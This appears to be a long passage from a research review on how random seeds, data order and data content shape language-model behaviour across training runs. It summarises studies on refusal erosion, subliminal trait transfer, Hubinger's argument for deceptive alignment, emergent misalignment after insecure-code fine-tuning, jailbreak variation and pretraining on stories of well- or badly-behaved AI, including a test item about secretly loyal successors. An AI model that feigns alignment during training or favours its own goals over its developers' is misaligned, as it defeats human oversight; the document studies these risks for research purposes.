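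After preference training, the web-text branch's refusal rate on harmful requests fell 32.2 points, averaged over three test sets, and the safety-text branch's fell 24.0 points. The safety-text branch's refusal rate had started no higher, so a test before preference training would not have predicted the difference. Lu and colleagues also replaced preference training with reinforcement learning on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both branches learned the task equally well, but the web-text branch's refusal rate fell 16.9 points and the safety-text branch's fell 6.1 points.

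The order of the training text mattered as well as its content. Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on the same filtered web text and the same safety text, but in opposite orders. On one test set, refusal fell by 2.6 points in the branch trained on the safety text last and by 12.7 points in the branch trained on it first. The corresponding drops were 25.2 and 44.2 points on the second test set, and 34.8 and 50.7 points on the third.

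These experiments use three seeds for fine-tuning, preference training and evaluation, but not for the window of 500 million tokens, so most of the corpora have only one independent run of the window. The order test makes it less likely that the results are due to chance, and so does a repetition with a Pythia model, where the losses were 25.3 points for web text and 10.5 for safety text. Lu and colleagues treat the repetition only as supporting evidence because its branches already differed after the first stage.

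The retained refusals weren't especially selective, since the safety-text branch also refused more harmless requests. That branch scored about 0.9 points lower on tests of general ability. A separate classifier detected at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' answers were.

The effect also shrank as the model's earlier training grew. When the same 500 million tokens were added after 504 billion tokens of training, the advantage of safety text was 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5. After 4 trillion, it was about 0.5 points. If the effect depends on the relative size of the window, a model that had read 4 trillion tokens would need a final window of roughly 4 to 40 billion tokens to show a comparable effect. In our assistant, a batch of crime novels near the end of pretraining could have left refusals unchanged at first and still affected which refusals survived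 the last stage.

### Traits that pass between models with the same start

Two branches with the same parent can influence each other in a way that unrelated models mostly cannot. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A researcher tells a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats and asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. A second copy of the original model, the student, then trains on the remaining lists without the instruction about cats. When the researcher asks the student for its favourite animal, it names cats much more often than before.

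Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem about models that share starting weights. A version with squared error shows the idea. Let the teacher's weights be $W_0 + \Delta_T$, where $\Delta_T$ is a small change that gave it the trait. For any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs then differ from those of the original model by about $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ describes how each output responds to each weight. A student that starts at $W_0$ and takes one small step of size $\eta$ to imitate those outputs changes its weights by

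$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. If the teacher acquired the trait by a gradient step, the student's step also moves it towards the trait or, at worst, leaves it where it was. For a student with other starting weights, the matrix is different and most of the difference in outputs has nothing to do with cats, so the guarantee no longer holds. The argument covers only small steps, and the effect could be too small to notice.

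The controls fitted this account. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights. Shuffling all the numbers across the teacher's answers sharply reduced the effect in one OpenAI model, which suggests that the effect depended more on the order of the numbers than on which numbers occurred.

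Two copies of a finished base model share every step of pretraining as well as their starting weights. Tang and colleagues separated these factors with small Pythia and OLMo models. They found that the released Pythia models that were supposed to differ only in starting weights actually had the same starting weights, so they trained two new models. They fine-tuned students, under many settings, on numbers generated by a teacher with a favourite animal, and counted how many students gave that animal a higher probability than any control student did. The control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

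| Difference between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: none (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia: data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia: starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia: both | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo: none (same model) | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo: corpus | 37% | 2.1 points |
| OLMo: starting weights | 48% | 3.4 points |
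| OLMo: both | 37% | 2.5 points |

Every group had far more successes than chance would produce, so some transfer can happen without shared starting weights. But the effect was much stronger between copies of the same finished model. Shared starting weights helped in Pythia and made no clear difference in OLMo. The last column overstates the typical effect because it leaves out the students that failed to beat the controls. When the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word instead of its numbers, even being the same model gave no advantage.

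Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it appeared only when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small correction to the weights and leaves the originals unchanged, and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the surrounding text. A student trained with the Qwen models' standard opening instruction mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that instruction and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training. Tang and colleagues obtained transfer while training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA is not necessary, but they agree that the strength of the effect varies greatly with the settings.

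Tang and colleagues also paired teachers and students from different checkpoints of one Pythia run. Preferences transferred weakly through numbers when both models came from early checkpoints, and transfer rose sharply later in pretraining. The ability to pass on a preference developed separately from the ability to pick one up, so some checkpoints were good teachers but poor students. The preferences tested were harmless ones for animals, trees and colours. If refusals can pass between models in the same way, our assistant could have picked up its odd line from numbers or other unrelated text that a sibling model wrote.

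### Dating when an outcome settles

A branching experiment can date an outcome, meaning that it can find the point in training after which later noise no longer changes it. Let $y$ be some measure of the finished model, such as how often it grants the short-story request. The variance of $y$ between runs of one recipe splits at any step $k$ into two parts:

$$\sigma_r^2 = \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid W_k]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid W_k)\big]$$

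The first part is the variation that already exists in the weights at step $k$. The second is the variation that noise after step $k$ can still add. A researcher estimates it by training many branches from the same checkpoint and comparing the results. Averaged over runs, the second part can only shrink as $k$ grows, but in a single run it can grow for a while if training brings the network close to a tipping point.

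Suppose the developer trains 20 branches from each of three checkpoints, with a new data order each time. The odd line appears in 9 of the branches from early in pretraining, 18 of those from the end of pretraining, and all 20 of those from halfway through post-training. In this run, the line was uncertain early in pretraining and nearly certain by the end of it. Even with 20 out of 20, the chance that another branch would lack the line could be as high as about 15%. Late branches also take less time. On the timings that Ettinger and colleagues report for Olmo 3, ten repeats of post-training would take about 90 days on the cluster, compared with 560 for ten complete runs.

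The date applies to one run, and a second run might reach the end of pretraining with no tendency towards the line at all. It also holds only if the rest of the training recipe stays the same. The branches that Lu and colleagues compared had nearly the same refusal rates after supervised fine-tuning, but a different next stage could have lowered those rates by different amounts. Different outcomes also have different dates, since a network can settle into its basin early in training while its answers to borderline requests are still changing. The date doesn't identify the cause, so the developer has to change one factor and train again to find it.

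## How much models differ when the whole run is repeated

A branching experiment can show when an outcome settled in one run, but not whether another run would have reached it. To find out, a researcher has to repeat the training with new random initial weights and a new data order, then compare the finished models.

How much models from repeated runs differ depends on the recipe's path dependence, meaning how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training run. If path dependence is high, a new seed can produce a model that handles unfamiliar inputs quite differently, so test results for one model hold only for that model. If it is low, similar runs converge on much the same solution, and the resulting models agree even on inputs unlike the training data. A developer can then train once, test that model thoroughly and apply the results to other models trained with the same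 recipe.

High path dependence is easier to establish than low path dependence. One pair of reruns that treat the scam email differently is enough to show that the seed matters, but two networks that agree on a million prompts could still disagree on the next. Path dependence probably varies between recipes, so a result for one may not hold for others. Checks during training are more useful when path dependence is high, because the traits a model has halfway through tend to persist. When it is low, later training may erase whatever an early check found, and every run still produces much the same model.

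### Deceptive alignment in both cases

Path dependence is central to *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a 2022 talk by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. A deceptively aligned model has a goal of its own and behaves well in training only so that it can pursue that goal later. In training it acts exactly like a model with the intended goal, so the training data cannot favour one over the other. Which model training produces depends on inductive biases, the tendencies of a training process to find one solution over another that fits the data equally well.

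Hubinger splits the argument in two because high and low path dependence call for different comparisons. With high path dependence, the route training takes matters, so he compares how many successive changes lead to each kind of model and how much each change improves performance. With low path dependence, he can ignore the route and compare the finished models. In both cases he assumes training tasks so varied that a model can do well only by fully understanding what its trainers want.

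For high path dependence, Hubinger starts from the rough proxies for the intended goal that a model learns early in training. In one experiment, the coin in a game was always at the right-hand end of the screen, and the agent learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Further training improves both the proxies and the model's knowledge of the world, until the model understands what its trainers want better than its own goals reflect. Training can then improve the model in three ways. It can perfect the proxies, which takes many steps with shrinking gains. It can make the model aim at whatever its trainers want, but it then has to specify exactly whose wishes count, and every small error lowers performance. Or it can turn an existing goal into a long-term one. A model that wants coins forever, and understands how training works, has a reason to do exactly what its trainers want for now.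 Hubinger thinks this last route is the shortest, since one simple change brings nearly all the improvement.

For low path dependence, he compares how simple and how fast the finished models are. A model with the intended goal has to store a description of it, which gets longer as the goal gets more complicated. A deceptive model can have any long-term goal, including a very simple one, and work out the intended goal from its knowledge of the world, so a preference for simple solutions favours deception. A preference for fast computation disfavours deception, because deceptive reasoning takes extra steps. But he expects that developers would avoid a strong preference for speed because it would make models generalise worse.

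Hubinger concludes that deception is the more likely outcome whether path dependence is low or high. He leans slightly towards low, but thinks either is possible, as is something in between. With low path dependence, a recipe that leads to deception does so every time, and a competitor's similar recipe probably does too. With high path dependence, some runs might avoid deception because good stand-ins happened to form early. Reruns could not easily show which case holds, though, since deceptive and aligned models would pass the same tests. The argument also relies on simplifications. He considers one plausible route to each kind of model and two of many inductive biases, and says real systems will be messier.

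### Equal scores, unequal generalisation

Part of Hubinger's evidence for high path dependence comes from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. McCoy and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT repeatedly on the same data with different seeds. The models scored similarly on the usual test, but on a different kind of test some pairs of models performed alike and others completely differently.

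This could happen in a task such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A classifier can do well on ordinary examples by checking whether the two sentences share most of their words. This shortcut fails on "the nurse thanked the pilot" and "the pilot thanked the nurse", but few training examples look like that, so chance can decide whether a run learns the shortcut or the real rule.

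D'Amour and colleagues named the general problem underspecification. A training recipe is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data but behave differently on other kinds of data. Scores on that held-out data give no basis for choosing between these models, however large the test set is.

McCoy's runs all started from one pretrained network, so their differences arose in fine-tuning. Sellam and colleagues pretrained 25 BERT models, the MultiBERTs, with the same recipe but different seeds, which lets researchers study the variation that pretraining adds. But the models are all the same size, and BERT fills in blanks in a text instead of continuing it as today's assistants do.

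### Fifty runs of Pythia

Van der Wal and colleagues did the same for models that continue text. They repeated Pythia's training nine times at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, for a total of fifty runs including the original five. Each new run had its own starting weights and batch composition.

Average performance was mostly stable. Runs of one size had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, improved at about the same points in training, and represented grammatical information in similar ways. Individual answers agreed much less. The researchers compared each run's answers with those of the original run using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

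$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two runs give the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5 after roughly 10,000 of the 143,000 training steps. On a four-option test where chance agreement is 25%, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs choose the same option on 62.5% of questions.

Agreement was higher earlier in training, with a kappa of about 0.7 around step 1,000. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models were all choosing the same wrong answers then. Agreement between reruns therefore does not always mean that the models have learned the right thing.

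Two of the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 at the largest size, had sudden spikes in training loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. The researchers summarised each checkpoint by statistics of its weights and fitted a model that sorted the checkpoints into five successive states. Normal runs went through these states in order. The two outliers left one state too early and later fell back to a previous one, and this began long before their test scores dropped. A developer might want to use this signal to stop a bad run early, but reliable prediction required at least 120,000 steps, or 84% of the run.

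Two bad runs out of ten is a high rate for a recipe that looks stable on average. With so few runs, though, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

Scores on gender bias tests varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to small, unreliable tests rather than real differences between the models. They may be right, but we would also expect bias to vary if path dependence were high, so we would need better tests to tell the two explanations apart.

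### Four phases of agreement and disagreement

Multiple-choice answers are a coarse measure, because two models can choose the same option with very different confidence. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full probabilities that Pythia models assign to the next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence

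$$D(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_{s} p(s)\,\log\frac{p(s)}{p'(s)}$$

where $p(s)$ and $p'(s)$ are the probabilities that two runs give to token $s$ in the same context. The divergence is zero when the two runs make identical predictions and grows as they differ. Fehlauer and his co-authors averaged it over pairs of runs, with five runs at each size, and over 4,662 tokens of held-out text. They found that the runs did not simply become more alike.

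| Phase | Training steps | Differences between runs | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | Almost constant | Nearly nothing; every token is about equally likely |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Shrink quickly | How common each token is, regardless of context |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Grow quickly | To use the preceding words |
| Slow reconvergence | From 2,000 | Shrink slowly | To predict better from context |

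The third phase is surprising because the models moved further apart even as their predictions of real text improved throughout. This can happen when runs start from the same wrong answer and improve on it in different ways. Here, every run first learns nearly the same table of word frequencies, then starts to use context differently from the others. The fourth phase begins at about the time the models develop the induction circuit, the mechanism for continuing repeated phrases described earlier. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that this circuit may also stabilise training, though the only evidence for that is the timing.

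By the end of training, runs largely agreed about frequent words and about function words such as "the" and "of", but disagreed more about nouns, verbs and adjectives. For rare words, they were further apart than before training started. The data contain millions of examples of how to use "the", so chance has little effect on what a run learns about it, but perhaps only a handful for an unusual name.

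Fehlauer and colleagues found a similar pattern on a grammar test. They also found one in the MultiBERTs, for the two phases that the available checkpoints cover. They caution that their text sample was small and entirely English, and that some of the pattern might have come from the step size, which was still rising during the early phases.

### Why averages agree better than answers

Fifty Pythia runs with similar accuracy and a kappa of only 0.5 may look contradictory, but simple arithmetic can produce both. Suppose a test has $N$ questions, and a share $q$ of all the runs that the recipe could produce would answer any given question correctly. Two runs then differ on a question, with one right and the other wrong, with probability $2q(1-q)$. If the questions are unrelated to one another, the standard deviation of the total score between runs is

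$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{N}}$$

With 1,000 questions and $q = 0.7$, two runs differ on 42% of the questions, but the standard deviation of their scores is only 1.4 percentage points because the differences mostly cancel out.

The cancelling depends on the questions being unrelated. If the results on any two questions have a correlation of $\rho$ across runs, the variance of the score is multiplied by $1 + (N-1)\rho$. A correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation in the example from 1.4 to nearly 15 points. Questions about history, chemistry and grammar have little in common, so results on a general benchmark are close to uncorrelated. Results are more correlated when all the questions test one disposition. If a model happens to learn in training that a fictional purpose excuses a scam email, it will grant hundreds of similar requests, and adding more questions of the same kind will not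 average the effect away.

General benchmarks can also be noisy when models are small. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that new starting weights or a reshuffled corpus can shift accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points in models with about 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens of training. Researchers often claim improvements of about 2 points at this scale, so some of those improvements are probably due to the seed. He also notes that how well a model handles inputs longer than those in its training often depends on the seed and the order of the data.

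To remove the noise, he replaces natural text with synthetic tasks that each test one skill and have unlimited data. This gives cleaner comparisons between network designs, but it does not show how much models trained on ordinary text vary.

Researchers do not always measure this variation. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested whether a short warm-up on artificial sequences, such as interleaved brackets, improves later training on text. They call a gain stable if its mean exceeds its standard deviation across checkpoints of the same run. That deviation measures how much the score varies within one run, so a run that scored high throughout by chance would still look stable. They ran two configurations, both with 3 billion weights, on three seeds each, and ran all the others once.

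The gap between two models can be steady on average but erratic on a particular test. In their longer runs, they compared two 3-billion-weight models, one with the warm-up and one without, at five stages of training, up to 100 billion tokens. The model with the warm-up was ahead every time by 1.1 to 1.6 points on the average of ten benchmarks, but on the grammar test it ranged from 10.3 points behind to 1.3 points ahead.

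### Emergent misalignment with two seeds

Benchmarks measure ability, but a developer who cares about safety also needs to know whether dispositions vary between runs. One well-studied case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. After they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying it wanted to take over the world.

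Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and with 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion weights. They fine-tuned two versions of each model on 5,400 examples of code, one on insecure code and the other on secure code. Both versions completed each of 240 neutral sentence openings (for example, one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal) three times. A judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The difference between the two versions' scores separates the effect of insecure code from the damage that any fine-tuning can do.

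The whole procedure was run with two seeds for each open model. The effect was statistically significant with both seeds in only two of the 12 models, and with one seed in three more. In the other seven, it was not significant with either seed.

| Open model | Weights | Loss of alignment, first seed | Loss of alignment, second seed | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 | Both seeds |
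| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 | Both seeds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06 | Second only |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29 | Second only |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00 | Second only |

The two runs for each model used different fine-tuning seeds but started from the same released weights, so the comparison leaves out everything that a new pretraining run could have changed. In the terms of the previous section, the runs are branches from a checkpoint at the start of the last stage. The effect of repeating all of a model's training could well be larger.

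The labels sometimes exaggerate the differences between seeds. With the first seed, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base's loss of 1.34 points was not significant, while Qwen3-235B's loss of 1.02 points was. The threshold depends on how much the completions vary, so a model can count as inconsistent because one of two fairly similar results fell just short of significance. For Llama-3.1-70B, the loss doubled from one seed to the other, which looks more like a real difference. The second seed also gave the larger loss in all five models. If both seeds were equally likely to do so, this would happen by chance about one time in 32, so it may be a coincidence. It could also mean that the second seed put the training examples in an order that was worse for every model.

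If a model became misaligned in 30% of fine-tuning runs, two runs with different seeds would both fail to show it about half the time, so some of the seven models without the effect might show it with more runs.

Even when both seeds produced misalignment, it could appear at different times. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints throughout training and looked for the last one before the effect became significant. For DeepSeek-V3.1 that was step 8 of 40 with either seed. For Qwen3-235B it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. They recommend stopping fine-tuning before misalignment appears, which on average preserved 93% of the coding skill. A stopping point that was safe in one run may be too late in another, so a developer who follows this advice has to test the checkpoints of each new run.

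The same researchers also fine-tuned the 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became significantly misaligned on the same questions. Bad medical advice is much closer to questions about harm and safety than insecure code is, so it pushes the model directly towards harmful answers. Insecure code pushes less strongly, and it apparently leaves some models near a threshold where the random seed determines whether they become misaligned.

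A second study also suggests that strong enough training data can override the details of a run. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice under several schedules for the step size, some of which repeatedly raise and lower it to push training towards different solutions. They looked for pairs of runs in which one was better aligned despite having learned the financial data at least as well. The largest such difference in alignment was small and shrank as they evaluated more answers. They varied the schedule and not the seed, so this is only indirect evidence about reruns, and it covers only one model and one dataset.

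Zhang and colleagues found signs that pretraining affects which questions a misaligned model answers badly. They could predict 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores across questions from a model's activations before the fine-tuning. A new pretraining run would probably change those activations. Two assistants from independent pretraining runs might therefore become equally misaligned on average but give harmful answers to different questions. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports a similar pattern for refusal.

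### Whether scale shrinks the differences

Most of the independent reruns in this section produced models far smaller than today's assistants. The 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 is 78 times the size of the largest Pythia model with ten seeds. If reruns at larger sizes produce more similar models, developers of commercial assistants could worry less about the choice of random seed.

Fehlauer and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that larger models differ less between runs. In the last phase of training, larger models became more alike faster than smaller ones, and the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. One of the five runs at the largest size, 410 million weights, was seed 3, an outlier in the work of van der Wal and colleagues. Including it should make that size look less consistent, so the trend may be stronger than it appears. Suzuki and colleagues, in the fingerprint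 study described earlier, also found that models from different seeds became harder to tell apart as training went on. Allen-Zhu reports that differences between network designs are hard to see at 1.3 billion weights but clear in early results from larger runs with 1 to 2 trillion tokens. The noise may shrink with scale, or the differences between designs may grow.

These results concern predictions of ordinary text and scores on general tests, but the evidence on particular behaviours points the other way. Both Pythia outliers were at the largest size. The sudden swings that Wen and colleagues saw were in the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model, and two reruns that stopped at the same step could easily be at different points of such a swing. In the emergent misalignment experiments, the effect was stronger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity. Both consistent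 models had more than 200 billion weights, but DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, with 671 billion, showed a significant effect with only one of its two seeds.

Increasing scale may also shift the variation to other skills and dispositions instead of removing it. Results vary most when a model is on the verge of learning something, because small differences in when each run learns it make the final models very different. A larger model has long since learned simple grammar, but it may be on the verge of learning harder skills, or of developing dispositions that a small model can't have.

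Direct tests on larger models take a lot of computation. Van der Wal and colleagues mention that Madaan and colleagues trained ten models of 7 billion weights with different seeds in 2024, each on 210 billion tokens, but did not release them. Yamaguchi and colleagues report that their experiments with 3 billion weights alone used about 1.07 trillion tokens and that further runs were beyond their computing capacity. On the present evidence, repeated runs of larger models probably do agree more about common words and general knowledge, because the training data contain many examples of both. That is a poor guide to whether they would agree on where an assistant draws the line between a scam and a story, since the data may contain only a few relevant examples.

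## Retraining with one factor changed to find a cause

A developer who suspects that crime novels in the corpus gave the assistant its odd line can train some models with the novels and some without. Because the developer chooses which runs get the novels, the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. Comparing two companies' assistants would not test the idea, even if only one company had novels in its corpus, because their training recipes differ in many other ways.

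Let $\bar y_1$ be the average rate at which the models trained with the novels grant the short-story request, and $\bar y_0$ the average for the models trained without them. If each group has $R$ runs and each model answers enough prompts to make sampling noise negligible, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\bar y_1 - \bar y_0) = \sigma_r\sqrt{\frac{2}{R}}$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation between runs of one recipe. With $R = 1$ the developer gets a single difference, which a new seed alone might have produced. Giving both groups the same seeds helps little, since one tiny change early in training is enough to produce most of the variation between runs.

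### How far apart two recipes must be

A study of refusal in 150 language models, six from each of 25 data recipes, provides a value for $\sigma_r$. In this study, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, the recipes differ only in their pretraining data. When one model is used to estimate how often a recipe's models give in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safety training), the standard error is 3.44 percentage points. With three base models, it falls to 1.99 points. Because both recipes' estimates have error, the difference between them has a standard error of √2 × 3.44 = 4.86 points with one model each. That difference must exceed 1.96 × 4.86 = 9.5 points to be significant at the 5% level. With three base models each, the threshold is 5.5 points.

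| Base models per recipe | Standard error of one recipe | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference | True difference found in 80% of experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.44 | 4.86 | 9.5 | 13.6 |
| 3 | 1.99 | 2.81 | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 3.0 | 4.3 |

The last column is larger because a true difference exactly at the threshold will fall short of it in half of all experiments.

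These thresholds assume that the developer already knows how much runs vary. A developer with three models per recipe and no outside information has to estimate the variation from those six models, and the standard correction for small samples then raises the threshold from 5.5 to about 7.8 points.

Real differences between recipes are often smaller than this. In the refusal study, the means of the 25 data recipes had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so two recipes picked at random would typically differ by about 4 points. When two recipes were compared using one model from each, their order disagreed with the order of their six-model averages 23.4% of the time.

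### Pretraining on text about AI

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about AI, from films in which computers turn on their crews to research papers on deceptive models. A model that later plays the part of an AI assistant might draw on this text for its idea of how such an assistant behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varying only the text about AI.

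Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 test questions from blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which serves the AI's own goals against its developers' wishes. In one example, the model is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the official specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which a model prefers the action that serves its own goals, averaged over eight ways of presenting the question.

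For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, other language models then wrote thousands of documents, such as news reports, lecture transcripts and science fiction, in which an AI faces a similar choice. The AI chooses well in one set of documents and badly in the other. The models wrote no documents for the 1,503 textbook questions, so those questions test whether any effect goes beyond the situations the documents describe.

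The four main models each read 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining:

- The unfiltered model read the text as it was. Tice and colleagues took its pretraining checkpoint from an earlier project, *Deep Ignorance*.
- For the filtered model, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, about 9% of the documents.
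- The other two models read the unfiltered text plus one of the two sets of documents, which made up about 1% of their training.

All four then went through the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and preference training on 270,000 pairs of answers.

| Pretraining text | Articles, before post-training | Textbooks, before | Articles, after post-training | Textbooks, after |
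|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% | 29.2% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% | 24.6% |
| With documents about badly behaved AI | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% | 19.0% |
| With documents about well-behaved AI | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% | 9.6% |

Training on documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment rate from 45% to 9%, and the rate fell just as sharply on the textbook questions. Post-training narrowed the gap between the models trained with and without these documents from about 36 points to 22. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 9.3% with the documents and 33.5% without them.

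Post-training made the best model slightly worse. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety examples in post-training, which dealt mostly with toxic content and dangerous requests rather than deception or seeking power. Post-training also removed most of the differences in personality tests, and the documents did not protect models from emergent misalignment. Models trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven tests of general ability.

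### What one run per condition allows

Tice and colleagues trained one model per condition. They say they lacked the resources to train with several seeds, and they cite the fifty Pythia runs of van der Wal and colleagues as evidence that training is fairly stable. Their error bars, of about one or two points, show how much the answers changed with the wording and order of the options. This is a useful check on the test, but it doesn't measure variation between training runs. The Pythia evidence is only partly reassuring, because average scores on general tests were stable across runs but individual answers often differed.

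If runs varied as much here as in the refusal study, two single models would have to differ by 9.5 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The drop from 45% to 9% is almost four times that, and chance would be a plausible explanation only if the standard deviation between runs were about 13 points or more. The 14-point effect of filtering is less certain, because a standard deviation of 5 points would put it in doubt. The rise from 45% to 51% with the documents about badly behaved AI could easily come from a change of seed. These comparisons rely on an estimate of variation from smaller models and a different test. Results on a forced choice between two options could easily vary more from run to run, especially as answers to thousands of questions about the same disposition tend to move together.

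The larger set of models gives more reason to trust the main result. Tice and colleagues also trained a model from scratch on filtered text plus the documents about well-behaved AI, and its rate was 4.2%. The other from-scratch run with the documents had a rate of 9.2%, and the two without them had rates of 44.7% and 30.9%. The researchers also branched from the unfiltered model's checkpoints. Adding the documents only during midtraining gave a rate of 6.0% before post-training, and adding them only in an extra billion tokens at the end gave 0.9%. These branches share the unfiltered model's pretraining run, so an unlucky pretraining run cannot explain the difference.

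The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining was less misaligned after post-training than the unfiltered model (26.9% against 34.9%), but the branches trained on them only late were more misaligned, at about 45%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. In their checkpoints, the first model's misalignment rate also dropped sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, for no reason they could identify. That run might be an outlier, and repeating it with a second seed would test this.

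Even a large, repeatable effect doesn't show which feature of the documents caused it. Two other sets of text, both fiction with admirable AI characters, reduced misalignment far less. One included a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a loyal AI companion. The successful documents may work because they are dense with relevant information, or because they closely resemble the test questions.

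### Other experiments with altered pretraining

Removing text from a corpus always changes something else as well. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered out biology that could help someone build a weapon, and repeated some of the remaining text so that every model read 550 billion tokens. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) kept the amount of clean text constant and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, so the runs with more toxic text were also longer. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) has the neatest solution. It gave the filtered model exactly the same batches as the unfiltered one, but did not use the model's predictions of the harmful documents to update its weights. This keeps the passage boundaries the same, whereas removing a document can shift the boundaries of every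 passage after it.

Adding text can also introduce a second factor. In the branching experiment described earlier, Lu and colleagues had only 219 million tokens of safety text and repeated it to fill a window of 500 million, so the safety branch differed from the web branch in repetition as well as content. They then trained another branch on a single pass through the safety text. On one test set, refusal of harmful requests fell by 51.2 points in the web branch, 35.7 in the original safety branch and 35.3 in the single-pass branch, so repetition was not the reason for the smaller drop on that test. They also found that 196 of the 1,000 prompts in another test set appeared in the safety text, and removed them.

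The biology experiment tested what the models knew rather than how they tended to behave. Its result should therefore depend less on the seed, since no run can learn facts that its corpus lacks. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models resisted fine-tuning attacks of up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of the missing material, while safeguards added in post-training broke down more than ten times sooner. However, the filtered models could use dangerous information given in the prompt.

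Li and colleagues trained models with about 1 billion weights on mixtures containing six levels of forum text, from 0 to 25%, using two seeds for each mixture. The base models were more toxic when trained on a larger share of forum text. However, adjusting the models' activations to suppress toxicity also worked better as the share rose, up to a point. Spreading twelve runs over six levels shows the shape of an effect but makes the estimate of its size less precise. If the effect is linear, the estimated change from 0 to 25% has a standard error of $0.85\,\sigma_r$, compared with $0.58\,\sigma_r$ for six runs at each end.

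They also report a p-value of 0.0002 for the claim that toxicity is easier to read from the activations of the model trained on the most forum text. That test compares many attention heads in two models. All the heads in a model come from the same training run, so by the standard of Lazic and colleagues the p-value applies to these two models and provides little evidence about the training recipes.

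Minder and colleagues had a language model write short first-person comments on about 10% of the pretraining documents, judging each document by a written set of values. Some models trained on these comments throughout pretraining and others only at the end, but the total set of comments was the same. Early comments led to better choices in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. Late comments did not, but they were enough to improve resistance to jailbreaks.

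A further experiment identified pretraining as the source of one behaviour. Minder and colleagues removed from post-training every example that cited a particular article of the written values. A model that had not seen the values in pretraining then never cited that article, but the model with early comments still cited removed articles 21% as often as usual. The researchers trained each variant once and limit their conclusions to their own configuration and seed.

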